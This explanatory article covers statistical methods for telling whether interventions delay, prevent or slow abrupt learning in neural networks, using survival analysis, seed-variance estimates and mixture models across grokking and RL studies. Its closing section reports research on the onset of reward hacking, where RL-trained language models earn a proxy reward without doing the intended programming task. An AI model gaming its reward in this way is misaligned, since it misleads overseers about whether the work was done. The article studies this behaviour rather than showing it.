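# Statistical methods for detecting shifts in when abrupt learning happens

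## What does it mean to shift or suppress abrupt learning?

In abrupt learning, a neural network makes almost no progress on a capability for a long stretch of training and then acquires it within a short one. Many researchers try to control it, either to make a useful capability appear earlier or to test a theory of what triggers the transition. Every such attempt raises the statistical question of whether the intervention changed when the transition happens. Two runs with identical settings can make the same transition at very different points, so a late transition after an intervention may be due to the intervention or to chance.

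Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a batch of examples. One complete training process is called a run. The initial weights and the order of the data are random, and a single number, the seed, determines both. People also call a run made with a particular seed "a seed", as in "we trained ten seeds". At intervals the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can test later to see what the network could do at that point.

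The best-known example of abrupt learning is grokking, in which a network abruptly succeeds on held-out data long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. When trained on half the table for division modulo 97, the network reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half before step 1,000. It had very little success on the other half until step 100,000, and came close to perfect accuracy there only near step 1,000,000.

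Abrupt learning covers much more than grokking. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found it in small transformers with various numbers of layers and attention heads, and under two optimisers. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found it in Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints from throughout training. They looked at ten seeds for each of five model sizes. The ability to repeat a string appeared at different steps in different seeds, and in some of the smaller models it had not appeared by the last checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues reserve "abrupt learning" for a sudden fall in the training loss and treat grokking as something else. The mechanisms may well differ, but the distinction matters little for a question about timing, because in both cases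 a run lacks the capability up to some step and has it afterwards.

### Onset times and unfinished runs

The onset time of a run, T, is the first step at which the run meets a stated criterion for having the capability. If A(t) is the score at step t and c is the threshold, then T is the smallest t with A(t) ≥ c. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) sets T to infinity when the score never reaches c. Power and colleagues set the threshold at 99% accuracy on held-out data, and others use 90%. How to determine the onset well is a problem for change-point detection.

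Each training run has a horizon, the step at which it stops whether or not the transition has occurred. A run that reaches the horizon without the transition is right-censored, which means that its onset, if it has one, comes later. For some of the operations that Power and colleagues tried, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks did not generalise within the step budget even with 95% of the table for training. Those runs may have been incapable of generalising or merely slow, and their curves look the same either way. The spacing of checkpoints causes a milder uncertainty. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart over most of training, so an onset is interval-censored, meaning that it is known only to fall between two of them. Baherwani and colleagues take the midpoint.

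Medicine has dealt with this kind of data for a long time. As Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain, a study usually ends before every patient has had the event of interest, and the unfinished cases rule out the ordinary methods. Two functions do most of the work instead. The survival function is the share of runs that have not yet made the transition at step t:

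S(t) = P(T > t).

The hazard is the rate at which those remaining runs make it:

h(t) = lim P(t < T ≤ t + Δ | T > t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to 0.

The hazard differs from a plain count of transitions because the condition after the bar excludes from the denominator any runs that have already learned. The hazard and S(t) determine each other through S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from step 0 to step t.

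Clark and colleagues say the standard methods require that censoring carry no information about what would have happened next. Stopping all runs at the same fixed horizon meets this condition, but stopping runs because their curves look hopeless does not.

### Why the average curve misleads

If five runs jump from a score of 0 to 1 at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 steps, their mean score rises from 0 to 1 in five increments of 0.2. With five hundred runs spread over the same period, the increments would be too small to see, and the mean would appear to rise gradually even though every run learned abruptly. When every score is 0 or 1, the mean at step t is the share of runs that have made the transition, 1 − S(t). A plot of the mean therefore shows how the onsets are spread over the seeds, but not how quickly any run learned.

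The hazard is a third way to describe the same five runs. It is the fraction of runs that make the transition in each 2,000-step interval, out of those that have not yet done so. One of the five runs makes the transition first, then one of the remaining four, one of three, one of two, and finally the last. The hazard therefore rises from 0.2 to 1, even though the transitions are evenly spaced.

Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in studies of animals and people. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites William Estes's early warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) blame group averages, among other habits of analysis, for the belief that animals learn reward tasks slowly. Their remedy is to shift each animal's curve so that all the curves cross a set performance criterion at the same point,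 and then average them. This recovers the shape of the rise but discards the onset times, which a study of timing needs, so the aligned plot can only supplement a list of onsets.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a pattern similar to the staircase, but across model sizes instead of training steps. They trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, success and failure. As the models grew, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the mean over seeds rose much more smoothly because the share of successful runs rose gradually.

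### Three effects that look alike

An intervention can make onsets later, it can reduce the share of runs that ever learn, or it can slow the rise once learning has started. The first two both show up in the survival function, which one can write as

S(t) = π + (1 − π) S₁(t),

where π is the never-learning share, the proportion of runs that would not make the transition however long they trained, and S₁ is the survival function of the rest. A delay moves S₁ to the right. A loss of learners raises π, the floor to which S(t) falls in the end. A slower rise belongs to the shape of each run's own curve, and S(t) registers it only indirectly.

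An arm is a group of runs with the same treatment, and the five runs above can serve as the control arm. The table compares them with three invented interventions. One multiplies every onset by 1.5. Another doesn't change the first three runs but stops the last two from ever learning. A third makes every run climb in a straight line over 6,000 steps, starting at the same time as in the control arm.

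| Arm | Scores of the five runs at step 10,000 | Mean at 10,000 | Mean at 16,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later onset | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Fewer learners | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slower rise | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With a horizon of 10,000 steps, all three interventions cut the mean score from 1.0 to 0.6. The slower rise can be distinguished by its individual scores, because it is the only intervention that leaves some runs halfway. A delay and a loss of learners produce identical final scores. Distinguishing them requires either the onset times, which are 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 steps for the delay and 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 for the loss of learners, or, better, a longer horizon.

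Averaging the onsets of the successful runs is even more misleading. In the delayed arm, those three onsets average 6,000 steps, the same as the control arm's mean, which hides the 50% delay. In the arm with fewer learners, they average 4,000 steps, so an intervention that only did harm seems to have sped up learning.

A slower rise can also be mistaken for a delay. With a threshold of 0.9, every run in the last arm has its onset 5,400 steps later than its control, although both began to improve at the same step. Recording when each run crosses a low threshold as well as a high one reveals the slower rise. The slowed runs take 4,800 steps to go from 0.1 to 0.9, while each control run crosses both thresholds at the same step.

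Some published experiments show a clear delay, while others make it harder to separate delay from prevention. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an intervention that blends each example's internal representation with another's. It delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average, and all ten seeds still grokked, so it shifted the onset without visibly preventing it. In a further experiment, the intervention kept the weights at their usual overall size, and 28 of 30 seeds grokked, with an average delay of 8,304 steps. That average leaves out the other two seeds, which have no onset to measure. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that suppression "delays or prevents" grokking, which leaves open which of the two occurred. On one of its tasks, the three seeds without intervention grokked between about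 9,500 and 17,500 steps, and a run with a suppressing penalty did not grok within the training budget.

A delay can easily be mistaken for prevention, as *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers rescaled a network's weights after every step to hold the weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, at a chosen multiple of the value at which a network groks without rescaling. At 1.3 times that value and their lowest learning rate, no seed grokked within 20,000 steps, and they had called this prevention in an earlier report. With a limit of 30,000 steps, most of the sixteen seeds grokked, at a median of 27,925 steps. In a repeat with a limit of 160,000 steps, every seed grokked.

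In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained the language model BERT with a penalty that discouraged attention to grammatically related words. In ordinary BERT runs, this attention and then a grammatical ability emerge abruptly between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Under the penalty neither transition clearly appeared, and Chen and colleagues conclude that suppressing the first prevents the second. Their analysis runs to 300,000 steps, about ten times the usual onset, which makes prevention believable. But in one of the networks that Truong and colleagues tested, raising the held norm by 15% multiplied the median onset by eleven. The systems are very different, and the comparison shows only that a tenfold margin does not prove a transition was prevented rather than delayed.

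### What counts as one piece of evidence

Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, and each checkpoint can be tested on thousands of questions, but all of these measurements come from one random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. If the transition comes late with that seed, every measurement will reflect the delay. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the general rule as "sample size is where you randomise". Weighing one male and one female mouse five times each gives ten data points but doesn't test whether the sexes differ. Likewise, five runs with an intervention and five without give a sample size of ten, however many checkpoints are measured. Measuring more checkpoints locates the onset in each run more precisely but doesn't show how other seeds would behave.

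What a run represents depends on which part of training was randomized. To avoid training language models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained model, gave its last layer new random weights 80 times and continued training each copy. These copies count as 80 units for a claim about retraining that model, but as closer to one for a claim about language models in general, because they all share the same pretraining.

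Comparing arms supports a causal conclusion only if the arms differ in nothing but the intervention. Randomly assigning seeds to arms achieves this on average. Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, describes random assignment as protection against selection bias and unforeseen trends. A researcher who reruns disappointing seeds in only one arm loses that protection. Reynolds also describes blocking, in which the experimenter groups similar units and randomly assigns treatments within each group.

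With matched seeds, each seed gets one run with the intervention and one without. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, both runs had the same initial weights and data split, and followed the same course until the intervention began. The difference between the two onsets is the effect of the intervention on that seed. If the untreated run learns at step 4,000 and the treated run has not learned by the end of the experiment at step 20,000, we know only that the delay exceeds 16,000 steps. Reusing a seed number does not guarantee a match. Zhao and colleagues point out that the initial weights one seed produces in models of different sizes are not meaningfully related.

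Even a perfect match shows only that the intervention as a whole made the difference. When Truong and colleagues held the norm below its usual value, grokking came sooner, but they could not distinguish this from the effect of stronger ordinary regularisation, the standard pressure towards small weights, and they claim no separate effect. Matching also does not make up for having only a handful of seeds. Baherwani and colleagues trained language models on synthetic data before natural text, using the same random initialisations as their controls, and the ability to repeat a word from its context tended to appear earlier. But they had four seeds, and they warn that with so much variation between runs, this leaves little statistical power to detect a real effect.

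Three families of methods deal with different parts of the problem. Change-point detection estimates where the level, slope or distribution changes in a sequence, such as one run's scores over training. Survival analysis estimates the distribution of onset times in each arm and tests whether the arms differ, even when some runs have not made the transition by the horizon. Hierarchical models give each run its own parameters, such as an onset and a speed of rise, and estimate how these vary between runs and how far the intervention moves their distribution.

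## How much does the onset vary between seeds in supervised training?

The more onsets vary between seeds without an intervention, the larger a shift must be for an experiment to detect it. The usual measure of this variation is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. If runs learn at 10,000 steps on average with a standard deviation of 800 steps, the CV is 8%, and a few runs in each arm would be enough to detect an intervention that delays the onset by 50%. At a CV of 100%, a few ordinary late runs could easily produce or hide the same delay. Grokking experiments have produced both low and high CVs, and much of the difference comes from which settings the researchers chose and which runs they counted.

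### A narrow spread at easy settings

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small feed-forward networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97 for up to 150,000 steps. The 384 configurations differed in task, network width, share of the operation table used for training, learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The onset was the first step with more than 95% accuracy on held-out data. Training diverged in 28 runs. Of the other 356, 297 grokked and 59 did not.

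Each configuration in this sweep had a single seed. To measure the spread, Kataria trained ten configurations with five seeds each. The median CV of the onset was 8%. Kataria reports a maximum of 18%, for a configuration with low weight decay and a low learning rate, near the boundary where runs stop grokking within 150,000 steps. But the paper's table of the ten configurations has no row with those settings, and it has one row with a CV of 68%, where only four of the five seeds grokked.

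The 68% is less alarming given that the mean onset in that row is only 350 steps. Kataria appears to have tested the networks every 100 steps. Onsets of 200, 200, 300 and 700 steps would give exactly the reported mean and standard deviation, so a single run that was a few hundred steps late could account for the figure. In another fast configuration, all five onsets are 300 steps and the CV is zero, which reflects the spacing of the tests more than the similarity of the seeds. Spacing hardly matters in a configuration with a mean onset of 11,060 steps, where the CV is 13.6%. The fifth seed in the 68% row is more worrying because it never grokked, and a CV calculated from onsets leaves it out.

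Five seeds also give an imprecise estimate of the spread. If onsets are normally distributed, an observed CV of 8% from five runs is compatible with a true CV anywhere between about 5% and 23%. The median over ten configurations is more precise, but it describes settings at which networks learn easily. Kataria picked the ten to span the range of observed onsets, which favours settings where the first run had succeeded. Even the slowest of them had a mean onset below a tenth of the horizon. At the lowest weight decay in the sweep, fewer than 60% of the runs grokked. With one seed per configuration, a failure there could be due to either the setting or the seed.

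Kataria also estimates that initialisation accounts for only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of the onset. That variance is measured across the whole sweep, in which the delay between fitting the training data and generalising varied about a thousandfold, so the share due to seeds would be small even if onsets differed a good deal between seeds at each setting. Testing an intervention at one setting therefore requires the CV across seeds at that setting.

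### Three spreads from the same runs

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, treat grokking as a first-passage problem, in which a network generalises once some quantity crosses a threshold. Their main quantity is V, the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks roughly exponentially after the network has fitted its training data. This gives a formula for the delay between fitting the training data and generalising:

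delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

Here V_mem is the value of V when the network has fitted the training data, V* is the threshold, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and κ is a correction the researchers have to measure.

To measure κ, they trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with 30 seeds, for up to 50,000 steps each. They defined the onset as the point where accuracy on held-out data reached 99%. For each run, they fitted a straight line to log V between the point where the model fit the training data and the onset. They kept the 20 runs in which the line explained more than 90% of the variation.

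This filter makes sense for estimating κ, but it badly distorts the spread of the onsets. Nine of the ten excluded runs had grokked, at 27,840 steps on average, while the 20 that passed grokked at 3,430 steps on average. The nine had poor fits because they grokked late and their fitting period included a long stretch in which V no longer fell steadily, so filtering by fit quality in effect filtered by onset.

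Truong and colleagues then lowered the criterion to 95% accuracy, and the late group disappeared. The table compares the three descriptions of these runs. The mean in the second row and the limits on the CV in the first two rows follow from the published group means and ranges.

| Runs counted | Criterion | Mean onset (steps) | Range (steps) | CV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 with valid fits | 99% | 3,430 | 2,340–4,760 | at most 36% |
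| All 29 that grokked | 99% | 11,006 | 2,340–46,880 | at least 103% |
| All 29 that grokked | 95% | 2,998 | 2,040–4,240 | 18% |

In the nine late runs, V fell below its eventual level and then slowly grew back, while accuracy stayed at about 95–98%. These networks learned modular addition as early as the others but took up to 18 times as long to perfect it. Truong and colleagues conclude that the late group is an artefact of the 99% criterion. The late group also depends on the architecture, since a second two-layer transformer, with layer normalisation (which rescales the network's internal signals), gave valid fits for all 30 seeds.

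Reporting only the 20 valid runs would have understated both the mean onset and its CV about threefold. The median is much less affected because, with 29 runs, it is the fifteenth onset, which belongs to the early group and so cannot exceed 4,760 steps. In a comparison between arms, the filter could hide a delay by removing late runs from the treated arm, just as averaging only the successful runs can.

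A short horizon can have the same effect as the filter. If these runs had stopped at 5,000 steps, the 99% criterion would have given the same 20 onsets and nine apparent failures. A researcher might then have concluded that almost a third of the seeds cannot learn the task. The criterion also affects the count of failures, on a smaller scale in Kataria's sweep, where 301 runs reached 85% accuracy within the horizon but only 287 reached 99%.

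The two studies also randomised different things. Kataria describes the five runs at each setting as differing in their initialisation, and each step used the full training set, so data order did not vary. In the first-passage study, the seed also determined which 40% of the addition table the network trained on. The 8% and 18% figures therefore reflect somewhat different sources of variation. Truong and colleagues elsewhere treat a CV of about 20% as unavoidable noise, but the ten runs at that setting include two architectures and two arithmetic operations, so seeds may not explain all of it.

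### Why seeds matter more near the boundary

Some seeds fail to grok at settings where most succeed. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) made networks grok by multiplying their initial weights by a constant. For one task, they trained networks on 300 examples for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) to classify snapshots of the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that point up or down, as ordered or disordered. At the larger multipliers, nine of the ten seeds grokked and one persistently failed. In modular addition, with five seeds per multiplier and 1,000 epochs, every seed reached 100% accuracy.

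Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that modular addition depends much less on the seed than the Ising task does. The failures are weak evidence for this, because even if one seed in ten fails, a set of five will contain no failures 59% of the time. The final losses are better evidence, since they varied by more than 50% between seeds on the Ising task and stayed within 5% in modular addition. The onset times need careful interpretation because they mark the epoch at which a run comes within 5% of its own best held-out accuracy, so even a run whose accuracy stays low has an onset.

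A simple model shows why seeds could matter so much more at some settings than at others. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, studied learning problems that are simple enough to solve exactly. In the simplest, the examples are points on a line. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, and the model has to place a dividing point b in the gap between them. Training moves b exponentially from its starting position b₀ towards x̄, the mean of the training inputs. Without regularisation, and for a start above the gap, the held-out error reaches zero at time

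T = log[(b₀ − x̄) / (ε − x̄)],

provided that x̄ is below ε.

With b₀ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the onset comes at 1.39 in the model's units of time if x̄ is 0. Raising x̄ from 0 to 0.09 delays the onset by 0.15, but raising it by the same amount from 0.40 to 0.49 delays the onset by 2.24. If x̄ is 0.5 or above, b never enters the gap and the run never generalises. The same small chance difference in the training sample therefore delays the onset only slightly when x̄ is far below 0.5, but by much more when x̄ is just below it.

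Real networks have no single x̄, but some behave similarly. In the experiment described earlier that held the weight norm above its usual value, an increase of 15% multiplied one network's median onset by eleven. Wherever the onset responds that steeply to a setting, small random differences between seeds should also spread it widely. This would explain why Kataria found a CV of 8% at easy settings while other experiments have wide spreads or outright failures.

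Grokking may fail when weight decay is too low or too high. In the first-passage study, no run grokked within 50,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.01, and some did not fully grok at 2. Truong and colleagues suggest that very strong weight decay shrinks the weights before the network has finished fitting its training data. The one failure in Kataria's 68% row came at a weight decay of 3, the highest in that sweep, so that run may have been near the upper limit.

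### Two clusters of final scores

The largest samples of seeds come from Zhao and colleagues, who trained 250 seeds at each model size on counting and 200 on addition. In the counting task, a small transformer had to list the numbers from one value to another. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, for up to 10,000 steps, and the test used sequences of 60. For addition, it trained on lengths of up to 35, for up to 30,000 steps, and the test used a length of 40. The outcome was the share of sequences that the network got entirely right.

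The two clusters described earlier for addition also appeared in counting. In one two-layer setting, about 25% of runs failed. With a single layer, every seed failed on longer sequences, regardless of network width, despite nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths. Zhao and colleagues infer that a network needs some minimum capacity to learn a skill, and that above that minimum, whether a run learns it depends on chance.

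The counting task also shows how a change in the share of successful runs can look like a change in how well the successful networks perform. As networks of a fixed depth became wider, mean accuracy fell over part of the range and then recovered. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was over 50%, and among those runs mean accuracy rose throughout. The overall mean fell because fewer of the wider networks succeeded.

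The pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues partly reinitialised came from Qwen2.5, a family of language models with public weights. Training continued on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The model with 0.5 billion parameters was reinitialised 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero while another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

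The models in the lower cluster do not answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mostly reflects whether a model uses that format and much less what it knows. The model with 1.5 billion parameters was already out of the lower cluster at the 10% mixture. It is unclear how many runs this result is based on, because the main text gives 80 reinitialisations per mixture and an appendix gives 20.

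In a fourth experiment, small language models learned to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting and 600,000 training steps. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which is to move the main auxiliary verb, and an incorrect one, which is to move the first auxiliary verb. On sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. Three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%.

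Clusters like these could in principle come from the way of scoring. A measure that gives no credit for a sequence with one wrong token can turn small differences between networks into large ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the loss, which changes continuously, and applied Hartigan's dip test. Let F(x) be the share of runs with a loss of at most x. The test statistic is

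D = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|,

where G can be any distribution with a single peak. A large D means that no single-peaked distribution comes close to the data. For the smaller Qwen model at the 10% mixture, the test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001. The ordinary language-modelling loss of the runs, by contrast, formed one smooth hump.

This is good evidence that the final outcomes form more than one cluster, but we can infer little from it about the onsets. Suppose the onsets of abrupt learners are spread evenly between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, and all the runs stop at 10,000. Half of them will have learned by then. With enough runs, the dip test will firmly reject a single peak in the final outcomes, even though every run would have learned by step 15,000.

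Zhao and colleagues trained the counting and addition networks until they had converged on the training distribution, which makes it more plausible that the failures were final. The failed runs might still have succeeded with more training, though, because grokking happens after convergence. Simply continuing those runs wouldn't work, because the learning rate declined during training. A longer run would need a new schedule, which would also change the earlier steps.

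### A long tail or a mixture

A few very late onsets and a few runs without an onset can come from either a long tail or a mixture. In a long tail, every run would learn eventually, but some would take very long. In a mixture, the runs belong to distinct groups, one of which may never learn. "Heavy" variance describes neither well. In statistics, a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. None of these experiments establishes that for onset times, and twenty or thirty runs at one setting would be too few to establish it. In the simplest model of Žunkovič and Ilievski, the tail is not heavy, because among runs that will generalise, the share still waiting at time t eventually shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). The runs with x̄ above ε are a separate group with no onset, so the variance of onset times can't describe them.

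The second model predicts a mixture even among the runs that learn. Examples now have D features, and the two classes fill two balls of radius 1, centred a distance ε from the origin in opposite directions. To generalise, the weight vector has to line up with the axis through the two centres. Its component along this axis settles quickly, but the perpendicular component, w⊥, shrinks slowly at a rate r = λ₂ + 1/(D + 2), where λ₂ is the strength of the weight decay.

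With many training examples and weak regularisation, the initial weights decide what happens next. If the squared length of w⊥ starts below 1 − 1/ε², the run generalises in the fast phase, after a delay that depends on those weights. Otherwise it has to wait for the slow phase. There, the network fits its training data when w⊥ has shrunk to some length c₁, and generalises when it has shrunk further to c₂. The delay between these two events is

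log(|w⊥(0)| / c₂) / r − log(|w⊥(0)| / c₁) / r = log(c₁ / c₂) / r.

The initial weights cancel out, so every slow run has the same delay. The predicted distribution of delays is therefore a continuous part plus a spike:

p(t) = q f(t) + (1 − q) δ(t − t_slow),

where q is the share of fast runs, f is the distribution of their delays, and δ stands for a spike at a single value. With ε = 1.5, the formula for q gives about 24% fast runs for three features and only 3% for five. The spike applies to the delay after the training data have been fitted. An onset counted from step 0 still depends on |w⊥(0)|, so a list of onsets would show a hump there instead of a spike.

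The early and late groups in the first-passage study look very much like such a mixture at a 99% criterion, but they merge at 95%, so the first precaution is to record onsets at more than one threshold. If two groups remain, continuing the unfinished runs gives the most useful data. Suppose that 20 of 30 runs have learned by step 50,000. The other ten may be never-learners, which will stay flat however long they run, or the onsets may have a long-tailed distribution, such as a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the onset follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1 (in natural logarithms), about six of the ten should learn by step 100,000, and the chance that all ten stay flat is below one in 10,000.

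It also helps to vary the sources of randomness one at a time. In the simplest model with two training examples per class, ε = 0.5 and no regularisation, 27% of training sets lead to permanent failure. That outcome depends only on the examples, so drawing a new training set would often fix a failed run but changing the initial weights never would. A researcher can check for this in real networks by training several initialisations on each of several data splits. If the failures are concentrated in particular splits or initialisations, the runs probably form a mixture.

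None of this can rule out a group of runs that would learn much later still. Cure models, which use survival data to estimate the fraction of runs that never learn, have the same limitation.

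## How much does the onset vary between seeds in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training examples, whereas in supervised training researchers choose them before the run begins. The model, called the policy, attempts a task many times. A program or another model gives each attempt, called a rollout, a score called the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A run that happens to find a rewarded behaviour early will produce it more often and collect more reward for it, and may soon produce it most of the time. Meanwhile, the reward stays flat in an otherwise identical run that hasn't found the behaviour.

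### Waiting for a lucky rollout

Many language models train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several rollouts on the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every rollout fails, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hard mathematics problem can stay unsolved for many steps for this reason and then abruptly become solvable.

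Suppose that each training step uses 256 rollouts, that each rollout has the same small chance of showing a rewarded behaviour, and that training always takes 60 steps after the behaviour first appears to make it dominant. The onset then varies between seeds only because the wait for the first appearance varies. This wait follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is almost as large as its mean when the behaviour is rare.

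| Chance per rollout | Mean wait (steps) | Mean onset (steps) | CV of the onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 100 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 391 | 451 | 87% |

In the middle row, quadrupling the number of rollouts would bring the mean onset forward to 70 steps and reduce the CV to 14%. Changing the amount of sampling can therefore change the spread as well as the mean.

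Real plateaus can end through gradual improvement rather than one lucky discovery. According to the theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), early rewards on long problems come mostly from lucky guesses, where the model reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning and learns little. Meanwhile, training on shorter problems keeps improving the internal features that the long ones need. If that improvement ends the plateau, the transition should happen at similar training steps across seeds, whereas a wide spread would suggest chance discovery.

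Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling by restarting training from one checkpoint with the same weights, optimiser state and data order, so that only the rollouts differed. They compared two continuations. Of 134 test problems that the model could not solve at the checkpoint, one continuation solved 12 and the other 8.3, averaged over three runs. Two continuations are too few to estimate a spread. The criterion also adds noise, because a problem counted as solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was correct. A problem that the model solves at a constant rate of 1% would pass that test 47% of the time, so it could seem to jump from unsolved to solved without any learning.

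The results on the training problems suggest that this happened often. The supposedly better continuation solved 120 new problems but lost 116 it had solved before, while the other gained about 118 and lost 103. An onset criterion for RL should therefore require a substantial success rate, or success at several checkpoints in a row.

### Ten identical runs that looked different

RL results varied with the random seed before researchers used RL to train language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

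This shows that such a difference can arise by chance, but not how often it does. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the division that puts the five best runs together will typically give a p-value below 0.01 even if the runs differ only by chance. Averaging a test along a learning curve also makes the result hard to interpret, because neighbouring points on the curve come from the same runs. Chance differences were still a danger in practice because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, it was not unusual to publish averages of fewer than five runs, or of only the best few from a larger set.

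The spread also depended heavily on the task. With PPO, a widely used algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for the mean score was 1,920 to 4,165 on the running robot, but only 2,589 to 2,847 on a hopping one. Henderson and colleagues suggested using power analysis to choose the number of runs rather than recommending a fixed number, and Colas and colleagues later worked out how to do this for RL.

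Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argued for confidence intervals and for the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores before averaging. The interquartile mean gives a steadier estimate of typical performance, but it would be a poor summary of onsets because the runs it drops would include the late and unfinished ones.

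### The onset of reward hacking

The best recent data on timing concern reward hacking, an unwanted capability. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is used in training, from the true reward, which records whether the model did the intended task. A model hacks the reward when it earns the proxy reward without the true one. This behaviour can start out rare and spread quickly once training reinforces it.

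*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 RL runs on programming tasks under 33 recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. The runs used two sizes of the language model Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

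SimHack is a simulator that predicts the distribution of onsets for a recipe before anyone trains with it. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, hacking or something else. It draws rollouts from these probabilities and updates them with rules fitted to earlier runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then tested it on eight recipes for the larger model, with ten seeds per recipe.

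For comparison, they tested how well real runs predict other real runs. They split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The average relative error was 23.5%, against 11.3% for the simulator. Five real runs also predicted the order of the recipes less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.67 against 0.85 for the simulator.

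These averages depend partly on how Deng and colleagues treated unfinished runs. If hacking never reached half of the rollouts, they set the onset to the horizon. Suppose four runs have onsets at steps 120, 150, 200 and 260, and a fifth is still unfinished at the horizon, step 300. The median is 200 no matter how late the fifth onset would have come. The mean is 206 if the fifth onset is set to 300, but 286 if it would have come at step 700. If three of the five runs were unfinished, the median would also depend on the horizon, because it would be 300. Survival methods avoid this problem by recording only that the onset lies beyond the horizon.

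One of the eight recipes appears to have had this problem. It had the lowest learning rate, and its error is exactly zero for both the simulator and the real runs. Probably at least eight of its ten runs reached the horizon, which would make the median of any five equal to the horizon. The simulator correctly predicted that hacking would not take over in time, but the zeros are not evidence of accurate timing. Without this recipe, the average errors are 26.9% for five real runs and 12.9% for the simulator.

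The first of those figures gives a rough estimate of the spread between seeds. If onsets are normally distributed, the medians of two groups of five differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, so a typical difference of 26.9% implies a CV of around 40%. That is about five times the median CV that Kataria found across ten grokking configurations. Among the seven recipes, the error of the real runs ranged from 8.8% to 44.5%, which corresponds to CVs from about 15% to 65%, but each of these estimates is imprecise because it is based on only ten runs.

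All ten runs of a recipe had the same starting model and prompt order, so most of this spread probably comes from the sampling of rollouts. Also reshuffling the prompts for each seed might increase the spread.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the size of the simulator's lead. Even a perfect prediction of a recipe's true median would miss the median of five held-out runs, because five runs are a small sample. The expected miss is about 0.7 times the difference between the medians of two groups of five runs, or 19% here. The simulator missed by only 12.9%, so chance probably lowered its error somewhat on these recipes. The finding that five runs are a poor guide to the typical onset is more secure.

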